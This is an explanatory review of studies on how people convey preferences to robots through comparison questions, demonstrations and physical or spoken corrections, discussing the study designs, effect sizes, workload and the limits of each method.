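The instructions may partly explain the lower accuracy in the delivery task. Participants heard that they should avoid asphalt and that crossing grass might waste energy. They could not have inferred from this that the intended reward function penalised asphalt two and a half times as much as an equal length of grass.

### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

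A robot may start asking questions after its owner has given some demonstrations. If she watched the laptop while guiding the arm and forgot about the person sitting next to it, the robot may wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind a hot mug near people, and it will need several questions to correct this. Merker and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is a corrected prior, in which the robot keeps what it learned about the features she taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected one, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. The second is a sentence shown to her before the questions, naming the feature the robot is uncertain about and asking her to focus on it.

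Twelve people with an average age of about 24 tried all four combinations: neither remedy, each one alone, and both. Their assigned goal was to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and the person. Each participant answered 80 questions, 20 per combination: ten after lessons that had neglected the laptop and ten after lessons that had neglected the person. A program, rather than the participants, had generated the lessons, and the researchers told the robot which feature the lessons had neglected. A robot at home would have to work this out and could get it wrong.

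Both remedies improved what the robot had learned after ten questions. Compared with using neither, the effect size was 1.36 for the corrected prior, 1.55 for the sentence and 5.84 for both together. The effect size is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation across participants, so 5.84 means that nearly everyone's robot improved by a similar amount, though possibly a modest one. Such consistency is easier to get when every participant has the same goal and every robot starts from the same flawed lessons. Measured by partial eta squared, the prior accounted for 92% of the variation that remained after setting aside the other effects, and the sentence for 87%. The remedies also strengthened each other, with a partial eta squared of 0.58 for their interaction.

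Merker and colleagues tried many more cases in simulation, where the corrected prior raised the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. It lowered participants' workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 0–100 scale, while the corrected prior had no effect on workload. Yet when participants ranked the four versions, they showed no significant preference for the ones with the sentence. Some found it helpful, but one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without being told which one to focus on.

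They had a point. In simulations where the lessons had neglected only one feature, robots that used the sentence learned quickly at first but got worse as the questions went on. If an owner looks only at the mug's distance from the laptop, her answers show that she wants the mug further away, but not how close to a person it may go to achieve that. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, but they haven't tried this with people.

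They also compared the workload with that of 12 other people who had guided a robot's arm in an earlier study by the same team. Physical demand was 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small. Without the physical part, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. So answering questions takes less physical effort, but there is no good evidence that it takes less thought. For an owner who can't hold a robot's arm at all, the physical difference may be reason enough to choose questions.

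### The same pair on another display

Answers can also depend on how people view the clips. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people pairs of routes that a small wheeled robot could take past someone standing in a room. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from the standing person's viewpoint, and in a video from above. For any two of these displays, people gave the same answer to between 67% and 69% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

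de Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the display. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency, though, because nobody judged a pair twice on the same display, and participants had to choose even when they saw no difference. If someone's preferences stayed exactly the same but she picked the wrong route 19% of the time, her answers on two displays would match only 69% of the time. An error rate like that is plausible for close pairs, judging by the walking-robot test.

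The pattern of disagreements suggests that the display did make some difference. When people changed their answer, they tended to favour shorter, more direct routes on the flat screen and routes that kept further from the person in virtual reality. The researchers didn't test whether these tendencies were statistically significant, but they trained a robot on the answers from each display. The robot trained on answers from virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 m from the person, while the one trained on answers from the flat screen's view from above kept 1.20 m. This 13 cm difference might matter to someone standing in the robot's way, even if it may look small from above.

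Participants were more confident in their judgments in virtual reality, and about 81% ranked it the most useful display. But most households will probably choose on a phone. The robot could then perform the chosen movement once in the room, at a safe distance, and ask whether the owner still likes it.

### What people think they are judging

The choice formula adds up the reward a robot earns during a clip and assumes that people compare the totals. They may instead be judging whether the robot did the right thing. Suppose a robot is five steps from a desk and loses one point for every step it takes. It loses two points whether it takes two steps towards the desk or two steps away, so the formula predicts that people will like both clips equally. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer to the desk.

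Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones. When nothing depends on chance,

regret = best total possible from the start − (total earned in the clip + best total possible from the end)

In the example, the best possible total from the start is −5. The robot that approaches the desk has earned −2 and has three steps left, so its regret is 0. The robot that walks away has also earned −2 but has seven steps left, so its regret is 4.

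To find out which account fits people better, the researchers taught online participants a simple computer game in which a delivery van gains or loses money as it drives. Fifty people then gave 1,812 judgments on pairs of short drives. Random guessing would give each answer a probability of 50%. The model based on total reward gave the answers people chose a typical probability of about 54%, and the model based on regret gave them about 57%. The regret model fit people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

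Assuming regret helped most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, robots that assumed regret learned to drive almost perfectly more often than the others did. With 180 or more, both kinds always learned to do so. A household robot will usually have fewer than 90 answers. It can make the choice of model matter less by showing complete trips from the same starting point, because the two models then make the same predictions as long as chance plays no role.

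The regret model has a weakness too, because it assumes that people can recognise a good decision. An owner who doesn't know what the arm can do may mistake a necessary detour for dithering. The van game also involved no luck, so it can't show whether people give a robot credit for a sensible attempt that fails by accident. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, explains that the regret model can account for judgments of both decisions and outcomes, whereas total reward covers only outcomes.

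*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) offers another model, in which people judge a clip by what it shows and what they expect to happen after it ends. Someone who expects the robot to drop the mug will reject a clip that stops just before the robot sets it down perfectly. Her choice then reflects her trust in the robot more than her preference for how it delivers coffee.

People also care about style when the outcome is the same. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared robot movements produced by two methods on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 meant no preference. Every clip showed a success, yet the reported win rates imply that people had a preference in about 87% of the pairs. They favoured the new method in about 70%. Participants were told to consider how reasonable,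 stable, safe and repeatable the behaviour was, and whether it would make good training data. Because they gave only one score per comparison, we can't tell which of these qualities they were responding to.

The criterion people use to choose between two behaviours is fairly easy to change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, displayed either the total reward or the regret next to each clip of the van game. People's choices shifted towards whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers also shifted their choices towards it. This training carried over to a different game for people who had learned to use total reward but not for those who had learned regret, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out. Changing the wording of the question sometimes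 had an effect too.

This complicates the window-opening experiment, in which Cao and colleagues showed volunteers each clip's score as a "soft reference". They knew that people don't judge by the score alone, but it may still have influenced the volunteers' choices, and owners at home would have no such score. This also means that a robot should choose its question carefully, because "Which path do you prefer?" leaves the owner to decide whether she is grading the robot's driving or choosing how she wants her coffee brought every morning.

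### Ties and circles

Sometimes a person thinks neither clip is better. *PAWS* (2026) gave its ten participants no way to say so, and Cao and colleagues asked theirs to avoid ties. When people have to choose between equally good clips, their answers are close to random. The choice formula allows for that, but a robot that has asked only six questions can't learn much if many of the answers are random. Discarding ties is also a problem, because it makes differences look clearer than they are. In a large set of comparisons between chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were most common when two chatbots were closely matched, with a median of about 21% for those pairs.

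A tie can also be informative. In the earlier mug example, neither answer identified an owner who cares equally about her laptop and about speed, but "I like both the same" would have done so immediately. However, the robot has to know what she means by a tie, because she might like both clips, dislike both, or fail to see a difference. Knox and colleagues offered "same" and "can't tell" as separate answers and left out the "can't tell" ones, but Kadokawa and colleagues combined the two. None of these studies offered "both are bad" as an answer, which a robot could use as a signal to look for a different kind of route. Asking for a reason could help clarify what a tie means. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) allowed ties between robot videos and required a written explanation for each choice. It reports that the explanations made the answers more accurate, though an owner may not want to write one every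 time.

Preferences can also be circular. Suppose an owner prefers a wide route around her laptop to a medium one because it is safer, and the medium route to the direct one for the same reason. But she prefers the direct route to the wide one, because the difference in time is now large. A reward function can't represent this, whether it uses total reward or regret, because it ranks the routes by giving each a single score, and a ranking can't be circular. If she made each comparison once, the robot would conclude that she likes all three routes about equally.

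None of these robot studies reports a test for circular preferences, so it isn't clear how common they are. They would also be hard to detect. If an owner has a consistent order of preference but slips on 19% of her answers, about 15% of sets of three questions will look circular by accident. To tell a real circular preference from a slip, the robot would have to repeat the questions, and few owners would put up with that. Asking the owner what changed her mind might work better.

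### Which preferences suit a comparison

Comparisons work well for preferences that people can see in a short clip, such as keeping drinks away from a laptop, as long as the clips differ clearly in a feature the robot already measures. Ten questions at seven seconds each take little more than a minute, and people can answer them sitting down.

Comparisons also let an owner reject behaviour that would be dangerous to try. In a simulation, for example, she can watch a mug tip over her keyboard and choose the other clip. Merker and colleagues showed simulated clips because running every movement on a real arm would have been unsafe. A safety filter would have removed the bad movements, but they cite research showing that robots which learn only from acceptable behaviour overrate the behaviour people would reject.

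In principle, comparisons should be especially good for conveying trade-offs. Few people could say how many seconds of delay their laptop's safety is worth, but most could choose between a quick route and a careful one. The evidence for this is limited, despite the high accuracy figures, because participants in the studies by Merker and colleagues and by Tung and colleagues were teaching goals that the researchers had given them in a sentence or two. A robot that understands speech could have learned most of those goals from the same sentences. The studies show that people can convey an assigned preference with six to ten answers, but not how well they can convey their own trade-offs.

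Choosing between two clips is a poor way to convey fine adjustments, since people can't reliably rank clips that are almost equally good. It is also a poor way to convey preferences about things a clip leaves out, such as motor noise or the feeling of a robot passing behind one's chair. The robot may also take a feature into account but measure it badly. In a kitchen test with a real arm, Merker and colleagues measured the distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still get a good score. An owner could see the problem and reject the clip, but the robot would respond by changing the weight it gives to the same faulty measurement.

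Comparisons also miss circumstances that neither clip shows. An owner may want the quick route on weekday mornings and the careful one when her grandchildren are visiting. If the question doesn't specify the situation, she will answer for whichever one she has in mind, and the robot will apply her answer to both. The robot could ask about each situation separately, but six questions for each of five situations would make thirty, and it would first have to identify those situations.

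## What can people convey by demonstrating a task?

A person demonstrating a task can show the robot a behaviour it would never have come up with, whereas someone answering comparison questions can choose only among the behaviours the robot shows her. The demonstrator also doesn't have to put what she wants into words. Suppose an owner takes hold of the robot's arm and uses it to carry her coffee to the desk. The recording contains her goal (the mug on its coaster), the order of her actions (she pushed a newspaper off the coaster first) and the path she took around the laptop. It also contains her style, because she moved the mug slowly, kept it level and turned the handle towards her chair.

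The recording also contains things the user never meant to teach. If she stopped halfway because the phone rang, for example, the robot stores that pause as positions and times, like everything else.

The speed of a demonstration is an especially misleading sign of what a person wants. *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021) describes a test where ten people aged 23 to 28 taught a robot arm to pick up an object without stopping. All ten succeeded in the first trial, with an average of 19 rounds of corrections, but the paper concludes that non-experts are either unable to give fast demonstrations or uncomfortable doing so. A robot might wrongly infer from a slow demonstration that its owner wants her coffee delivered slowly, when she was only being careful with an expensive machine.

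Repeating the demonstration helps with some of these accidents. The phone won't ring at the same moment every time, so a pause that appears in only one of five recordings probably isn't a preference. But an owner who takes a detour because she can't reach across the desk will take it all five times, so repetition won't distinguish her detour from a preference.

### Guiding the arm, using a joystick or gesturing

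The way people control the robot also affects what it records. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, point out that joystick-style controllers make it easy to move in straight lines, so a straight path may reflect the joystick more than the owner's preferences. When a person guides the arm by hand instead, its motors only hold up its weight, and the robot may record where its hand went but not how hard the person pushed. When it retraces those positions later, it may stop short wherever something resists.

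Li and colleagues trained policies on recordings from one demonstrator, who performed each of three tasks 100 times with each device. Guiding the arm gave the best results for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but not for pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitizer. A force sensor could have recorded how hard the demonstrator pressed, but their robot didn't have one. At home, missing force data could also affect how well a robot learns preferences such as how firmly to wipe a table or how tightly to pack a suitcase.

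*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of demonstrating a task. Eight people aged 24 to 40 guided a robot's arm, steered it with a joystick, or moved a hand in front of a sensor while the robot copied the motion. With each method, they taught the robot to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe, and wrap a cable twice around a fixture. They gave 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times each.

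| | Guiding the arm | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful replays, peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Successful replays, probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Successful replays, cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Average length of a peg demonstration | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Average length of a cable demonstration | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.71 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
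| Frustration (1–7) | 2.14 | 3.57 | 3.00 |

Each success rate comes from only 16 demonstrations, or 24 for the probe, so one bad demonstration can lower it by four to six percentage points. On the two harder tasks, the gap between guiding the arm and using the joystick amounts to less than one demonstration. The differences in time and effort are clearer. With a joystick, people had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns and think about which button to press. This mattered little for the peg, which mostly required moving sideways and down, but a lot for the cable.

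All eight participants found guiding the arm easiest, and five would choose it again for similar tasks. Two preferred gestures, even though the sensor sometimes lost track of their hands. The joystick was the least physically demanding. Li and colleagues' 12 participants were all students of computing or engineering, and half were experts in training robots. They also found guiding the arm the most intuitive method, but most wouldn't use it to collect large amounts of data because it is tiring. Fatigue matters less in a household that records only a few demonstrations a month.

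Most failed replays in Vanc and colleagues' study came from slips in handling objects, such as a loose grip or a forgotten final step. Participants rarely misunderstood the task. People whose demonstrations worked seemed to have planned the whole movement before they touched the robot.

About 4% of the recordings were unsafe, meaning that replaying them could have damaged the robot or the equipment. The researchers ran each one only once and counted it as a failure. They don't report which teaching methods produced the unsafe recordings, so it's unclear whether some methods are safer than others. If the same rate held at home, an owner who recorded one new task a week would make about two unsafe recordings a year, without a researcher there to notice them.

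### Seeing the arm's limits

When people guide a robot's hand, they tend to forget about its elbow. Each joint can turn only so far, and a teacher may not discover the limit until the arm stops. She may also twist the arm into a position that lets it carry a mug to a desk but not set the mug down.

Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, tried to make these limits visible with an augmented reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room. A coloured arc appeared around any joint within 30 degrees of its limit and turned red over the last 10 degrees. The headset also highlighted parts of the robot that were about to collide, and warned when the arm was in a posture that made some movements difficult.

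The researchers divided 36 novices into three equal groups. One group saw these live cues as they taught the robot to put a block into a hole. Another had no headset but could watch the robot replay what it had learned after three demonstrations, and the third had both. All three groups then taught the robot to pour a drink without any feedback. In this second task, 49% of the replay-only group's demonstrations succeeded, compared with 83% for the live-cue group and 82% for the group that had both. Everyone had to produce six good demonstrations, so people in the replay-only group needed roughly twelve attempts, and the others about seven. The replay-only group's successful demonstrations also took longer, at 20 seconds compared with under 12 for the other groups.

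The groups that had seen the live cues had therefore learned something that lasted after they took off the headset, though it's less clear what. On the first task, the group with both kinds of feedback kept the joints slightly further from their limits than the replay group did, but while pouring, all three groups kept about the same distance. The replay group also left more room between the robot's own parts than the group with live cues alone (12.4 cm compared with 10.7 cm). Some participants who had seen the cues described moving the large lower joints first and then working upwards. This order may have helped them more than keeping a safe distance did.

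Once people had produced six good demonstrations, the type of feedback they had received made less difference to the robot. Bilal and colleagues trained one robot policy on each person's successful attempts. For pouring, 8 of the 12 policies worked in the replay group, compared with 11 in the live-cue group and 10 in the group that received both, differences that could easily be due to chance. For the block task, 9, 8 and 9 worked. Live cues most clearly helped the teachers, who wasted fewer attempts and found pouring less frustrating. The study excluded people who felt scared around robots or got motion sickness from headsets, but some robot owners will have both problems.

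### When the objects move

A successful replay shows only that a recording works when everything is where it was during the lesson. Moorman and colleagues used movement primitives to adapt one demonstration of each skill to new positions, and also tested what happened when the task or the room changed. Their 48 participants, with an average age of 26, had up to 40 minutes for each of two tasks, guiding a robot's arm to mix potting soil and to lay a table. They first listed the skills the robot would need, then demonstrated each one once, and finally combined them into recipes for whole tasks.

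Every participant could have the real robot replay what it had learned. A quarter of them had no other help. Another quarter could also preview the skill through a headset, which showed an animated robot performing it in the actual room. Of the rest, some got written advice from a language model and the others got both the previews and the advice. The researchers then scored the robots on two tasks that participants had known about while teaching, two new tasks using the same objects, and the two original tasks with the objects moved. For each scoop of soil, a robot earned one point each for reaching the bucket, scooping, keeping the scoop level while carrying it, and tipping the soil into the mix.

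| Help available | All tasks | Known tasks | New tasks | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 19.3% | 33.3% | 18.4% | 6.3% |
| Replay and previews | 31.9% | 42.8% | 27.8% | 25.1% |
| Replay and advice | 31.3% | 46.2% | 31.9% | 15.6% |
| All of these | 55.6% | 66.1% | 57.1% | 43.5% |

With replay alone, people could watch the robot fail but often couldn't tell why. "I'm not getting it, why it's not doing what I said," one told the researchers. Their robots completed only a third of the work on tasks they had prepared for, and almost none once the objects had moved.

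Across all tasks, the group with both aids did significantly better than each of the other three. Neither aid by itself was significantly better than replay alone, but with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points. Using both aids raised the score by 36 points, more than the two separate gains added together. People with both aids also spent significantly more time teaching than those with only replay or with replay and previews.

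These scores probably understate how well people could teach a preference to a more capable robot. Laying the table involved a simple preference, because one diner wanted the fork on the right of the plate and the other on the left. But half the points for each fork were for the skills of reaching and gripping it, which the robot had to learn from the same few demonstrations. A robot that could already pick up a fork would only have needed to learn where to put it.

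The language model gave advice on the list of skills and on individual demonstrations, which it judged from before-and-after pictures and a plot of the path the robot's hand took. People who asked for more advice on their skills tended to have slightly better robots, as did people who used the previews more, although this could be because keener participants used everything more. Advice on individual demonstrations showed no such link. The model sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that weren't there. Moorman and colleagues left this advice out of the system they recommend, but the group that scored 55.6% had access to it, so they haven't tested that exact system.

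They also asked participants how well they expected the robot to do. The group with both aids made more accurate predictions than the group with only replay, overall and on tasks with new goals or moved objects. The groups did not differ significantly on the tasks people had taught for. The better predictions don't necessarily mean that the aids helped people understand the robot. If everyone had expected a score of 60%, the group with both aids would have been wrong by about 4 points on average and the replay group by about 41, because one group's robots did better.

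### Splitting a chore into steps

The advice on skills addressed how to divide a task into steps, a problem that moving the arm more carefully cannot solve. Most people would probably describe laying a fork as one action, but the researchers' ideal version has four: go to the fork, pick it up, go to the correct side of the plate, and let go.

How a person divides a task into skills matters because a movement primitive adapts to a new layout by changing where the movement ends. If the person teaches the whole action as one skill, the fork's position falls in the middle of the movement, where the robot has no target to adjust. Once the fork and plate move apart, the robot may reach the plate without having picked anything up. With four skills, it can aim each movement at its own object and reuse some of them for a knife. But steps can also be too small. "Move left" isn't tied to any object,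 so it stops being useful when the layout changes.

One participant listed only two skills for mixing soil, "Scoop Material" and "Pour Material". The language model recommended separating the trip to each bucket from the scooping or pouring, and added that this would make the skills reusable. The participant, who had both the model's recommendations and a preview, said afterwards that the model "didn't say why", while the preview "would prove to me why". A preview could show the same skill applied to as many as four objects at once, each with its own animated robot, so people could see a badly chosen step go wrong. The two aids may have worked so well together because the preview let people see the reason for a change the model suggested.

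People who had less experience with robots or more negative attitudes towards them tended to use the previews less. If this also happens at home, the owners who most need the previews may benefit least from them.

People seem able to divide a chore into steps that make sense to them. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), 16 people taught a robot to move a milk carton from a box to a shelf. The robot had to lift the carton from above, put it down on a table and grip it again from the side, because the shelf left no room for a hand on top. Each person taught the task both as a single movement and in steps they chose themselves, and could repeat the whole process up to three times with each method. The researchers examined one recording and found that the person's steps often matched the researchers' own breakdown of the task. A program that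 automatically divided the same recording combined parts of the trip to the carton and parts of its delivery to the shelf into one step.

The researchers scored each method by how few trials a person needed before the robot succeeded. Ten people did better when they taught in steps, five did better with a single movement, and one did equally well both ways. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 30% of the time, and the average scores did not differ significantly. Eight people preferred steps, six preferred a single movement, and two favored both. Teaching with a single movement took less physical effort, while teaching in steps put people under less time pressure, because they could keep the steps that worked and redo only the rest. One participant compared this to being able to "save my work". People could also correct part of a single movement,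 but many found it hard to tell when to stop and kept correcting until the end of the task.

Teaching in steps also halved the share of trials in which people bumped the robot into other objects, from 18.6% to 9.1%. But people pushed the robot's joints to their limits more often, perhaps because they thought less about how its posture at the end of one step would affect the next.

In the milk carton study, a step only had to work as a saved point in one chore with one layout, so any sensible stopping point was enough. In the soil and table study, each step also had to work with other objects in other positions. The two studies suggest that novices know how a chore divides into steps but not which parts a particular robot can adjust.

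### What practice changes

Owners will get some practice as they teach their robots, and one study suggests that this improves their demonstrations. In *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2024) invited 28 students aged 18 to 31 to five sessions with a humanoid robot called Pepper. In each session, the students moved its arm to clear objects such as paper clips from two areas of a table and wipe marker from two areas of a whiteboard. Nobody told them how to do it, and the researchers watched from the next room. On average, participants cleaned 78.5% of the area in the first session, 89.7% in the third and 91.2% in the fifth. They also got faster and felt that the work took less effort, although they didn't find it significantly less demanding mentally or physically.

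People differed widely around this average. Nine did well on the table tasks from the start, and 15 started lower but improved, mostly in the first three sessions. The other four never averaged more than 67.5% on the table in any session. That is one in seven of the 28 participants, even in a group of young university students who had volunteered to work with a robot. These four mostly used one hand and rarely touched the robot's upper arm, while those who improved learned to hold the arm with both hands and steer it from higher up. Telling people early on to use both hands might therefore help, though nobody in this study received that advice.

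Pepper wasn't learning. At the end of each session, a researcher chose one of three recorded performances, in which Pepper cleaned a table fully, partly or not at all, to match how well the participant had done. The study therefore shows that people get better at moving a robot's arm, but not that they get better at choosing what to teach it. A person could become very good at guiding Pepper's hand to wipe a table and still teach fetching a fork and placing it on the table as one skill instead of two.

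Structured training may not speed this up. Ajaykumar, Hager and Huang (2023), in *Curricula for teaching end-users to kinesthetically program collaborative robots*, compared a training curriculum with practising alone and found no significant difference, though a small benefit is still possible. In *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, 40 people taught a robot over 200 sessions. Their teaching styles varied widely, but this had no effect on how well the robot performed. However, their lessons didn't depend on guiding the robot's arm through a movement, so an awkward grip couldn't spoil them.

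Participants in Aliasghari and colleagues' study gave four demonstrations per session, and most of the improvement had happened by the end of the third session, after 12 demonstrations. An owner who teaches her robot one new movement a month would need a year to get the same practice, and she would have more time between demonstrations to forget what she had learned.

### Teaching in a home

The people in these studies were mostly students and other young adults, and they taught robots tasks that researchers had chosen. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, August 2026) describes the design of a study that would change both, but gives no results. The participants will be people who care for older adults, professionally or as relatives, friends or neighbours, and have no background in robotics or computer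 science. They will teach a pair of robot arms in the Aware Home, a Georgia Tech research house.

The planned study has three visits. On the first, participants try to split chores into steps, then watch videos of how an expert would split and demonstrate them. On the second, they teach assigned chores with previews, replay and a language model's advice on their steps. On the third, they choose and define their own chores, answering the language model's questions until their descriptions are detailed enough for it to give useful advice. A comparison group skips the first visit. The researchers will measure how much of each task the robot completes, how well participants predict this, and how they rate the system's usability, their trust in it and their workload.

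If the group with the extra visit does better, it may be hard to tell whether the videos or just the extra practice helped. The researchers plan to adjust for the number of visits and demonstrations, but only people who make the extra visit get the training.

The third visit should provide the most useful evidence about preferences, because people will be teaching chores they chose themselves. But a robot could complete every step of a chore without doing it the way its teacher wanted, and the planned measures don't test for this separately. The teacher also won't be the person the robot is meant to help. A daughter might teach it to put her father's tea on the table to his right, where she always puts it, without knowing that he moves the cup to his left after she leaves.

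## What can people convey by correcting the robot?

Correcting a robot takes less effort than demonstrating a whole task, because the person only has to change what she dislikes. If the robot carries her mug to the right desk but holds it too high, she can push the arm down a little and leave the rest alone.

She also needs less skill at steering a robot, which even people who are good at the job itself may lack. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) cites an assembly experiment that found almost no correlation between how well people put parts together by hand and how well they did it by guiding a robot's arm.

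### Learning from a push

Many robots built to work near people give way when someone pushes them and then return to their planned path. An owner who wants her mug carried lower would have to hold the arm down all the way to the desk. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues proposed in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that the robot instead treat the push as evidence about its reward weights.

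The robot first plans the path that earns the most reward under its current weights. When the owner pushes the arm, it estimates the path she wants by bending the rest of its plan smoothly in the direction of the push. It then adds up each feature along both paths and adjusts the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The designers choose the step size α, which determines how much one push changes the robot's weights. The robot then plans a new path with the updated weights and repeats the process for as long as the person keeps pushing.

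Suppose the two features are the mug's height above the desk and its distance from the laptop, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot starts with a weight of 0 for height and 0.3 for distance, so height doesn't affect its choice of path. Its planned path scores 0.6 for height and 0.5 for distance. The owner pushes the arm straight down, and the pushed path scores 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 2, the weight for height changes by 2 × (0.3 − 0.6), or −0.6, and the weight for distance stays the same. The robot now loses reward for carrying the mug high, so it keeps the mug low for the rest of the trip without another push.

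Since the robot has changed a weight and not just one path, the correction can also affect how it moves in places where the owner hasn't corrected it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that a robot pushed closer to one table will move closer to a second table too. In their simulations, a robot that learned weights needed fewer corrections to keep coffee away from a laptop than one that only changed its path.

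Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds. The participants taught an arm to keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or keep it away from a laptop. The learning robot required less force and less time in contact than a robot that sprang back to its plan. Participants also rated it 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, and the other robot 1.7. But they found it no more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it sometimes "would seem to fall into another mode". The tasks were also made easier by having only one weight to learn in each, so a push couldn't teach the robot about the wrong feature.

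### Pushes that change too much

People can rarely change just one feature of a robot's movement when they push its arm. Suppose the owner drags the mug slightly towards the laptop as she pushes it down, so that its distance score falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The robot applies the same rule to both features, and the weight for distance drops from 0.3 to 0.1. It has correctly learned that she wants the mug lower, but it has also wrongly inferred that she cares less about her laptop. On the next trip it may pass closer to the keyboard, and she will have to push it away to correct the error.

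In 2018, the same research group proposed a remedy. The robot assumes that each push is meant to change only one feature, the one that changed most, and ignores the others. The owner can still correct several features by pushing separately for each. The table shows both rules in the mug example.

| | Weight for height | Weight for distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | 0.3 |
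| Straight push, either rule | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Push that drags the mug 0.1 closer, all features updated | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Same push, one feature updated | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Push that drags the mug 0.4 closer, one feature updated | 0 | −0.5 |

The last row shows how the remedy can fail. If the accidental change is bigger than the intended one, the robot learns only the accidental change.

Losey and colleagues compared the rules with 12 people aged 18 to 30, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup too high in one task, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer weight changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo their corrections. When both weights were wrong at the start, the robot also ended up with a better estimate of what people wanted.

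When only the height was wrong, though, the robot learned the height less accurately with the one-feature rule than by updating everything, probably because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the change in height that people intended. The one-feature rule didn't significantly reduce the time or force people needed in either task, and they felt about equally successful with both rules.

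### Pushes the robot can't explain

Both rules assume that the person is correcting something the robot measures. Suppose the robot measures only a cup's height, and its owner twists the robot's hand to level the cup. The twist will probably also raise or lower the cup a little, and the robot will treat that change as a correction to the height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot first check whether it can make sense of the push. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the owner pushed about that hard, she was probably correcting one of those features. If she pushed much harder, most of her effort must have gone into something else. The robot uses the difference to estimate β, the rationality parameter:

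β ≈ c / (u² − v²)

Here u is the strength of her push, v is the strength of the gentlest push that would have had the same effect, and c is a constant. A low β means the known features explain her push poorly, so the robot learns less from it, or nothing.

The researchers first used pushes from 12 people to work out which values of β should count as low. Another 12 people, aged 18 to 30 and mostly with technical backgrounds, then corrected a cup's height or angle. The method significantly reduced the robot's errors when the robot had no feature for what they were correcting, but made no significant difference when the robot had the right feature. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them or did the task any better, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

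This check can fail when features tend to change together. In a related test, 12 people guided the arm so that it kept a cup away from their bodies. Some of their paths also happened to stay away from a laptop. The robot measured distance from the laptop but not from people, so for those paths it inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy push, so a robot might ignore an owner with a tremor even when she is correcting something it measures.

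Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several pushes together, since an owner may need more than one to get the arm where she wants it. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* combines pushes with demonstrations and comparisons, without assuming that the robot knows the relevant features beforehand. Other researchers use language, because a person can name the feature the robot is missing.

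### Corrections in words

If an owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot learns which object matters and why. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's list of features after each remark. It first adds the distance from the laptop if that isn't on the list. It then broadens this to the distance from any electronic device if the owner seems to mean that. Finally, it removes features that look irrelevant, such as the distance from a wooden bowl. The remarks determine which features are on the list, and the robot estimates their weights from demonstrations.

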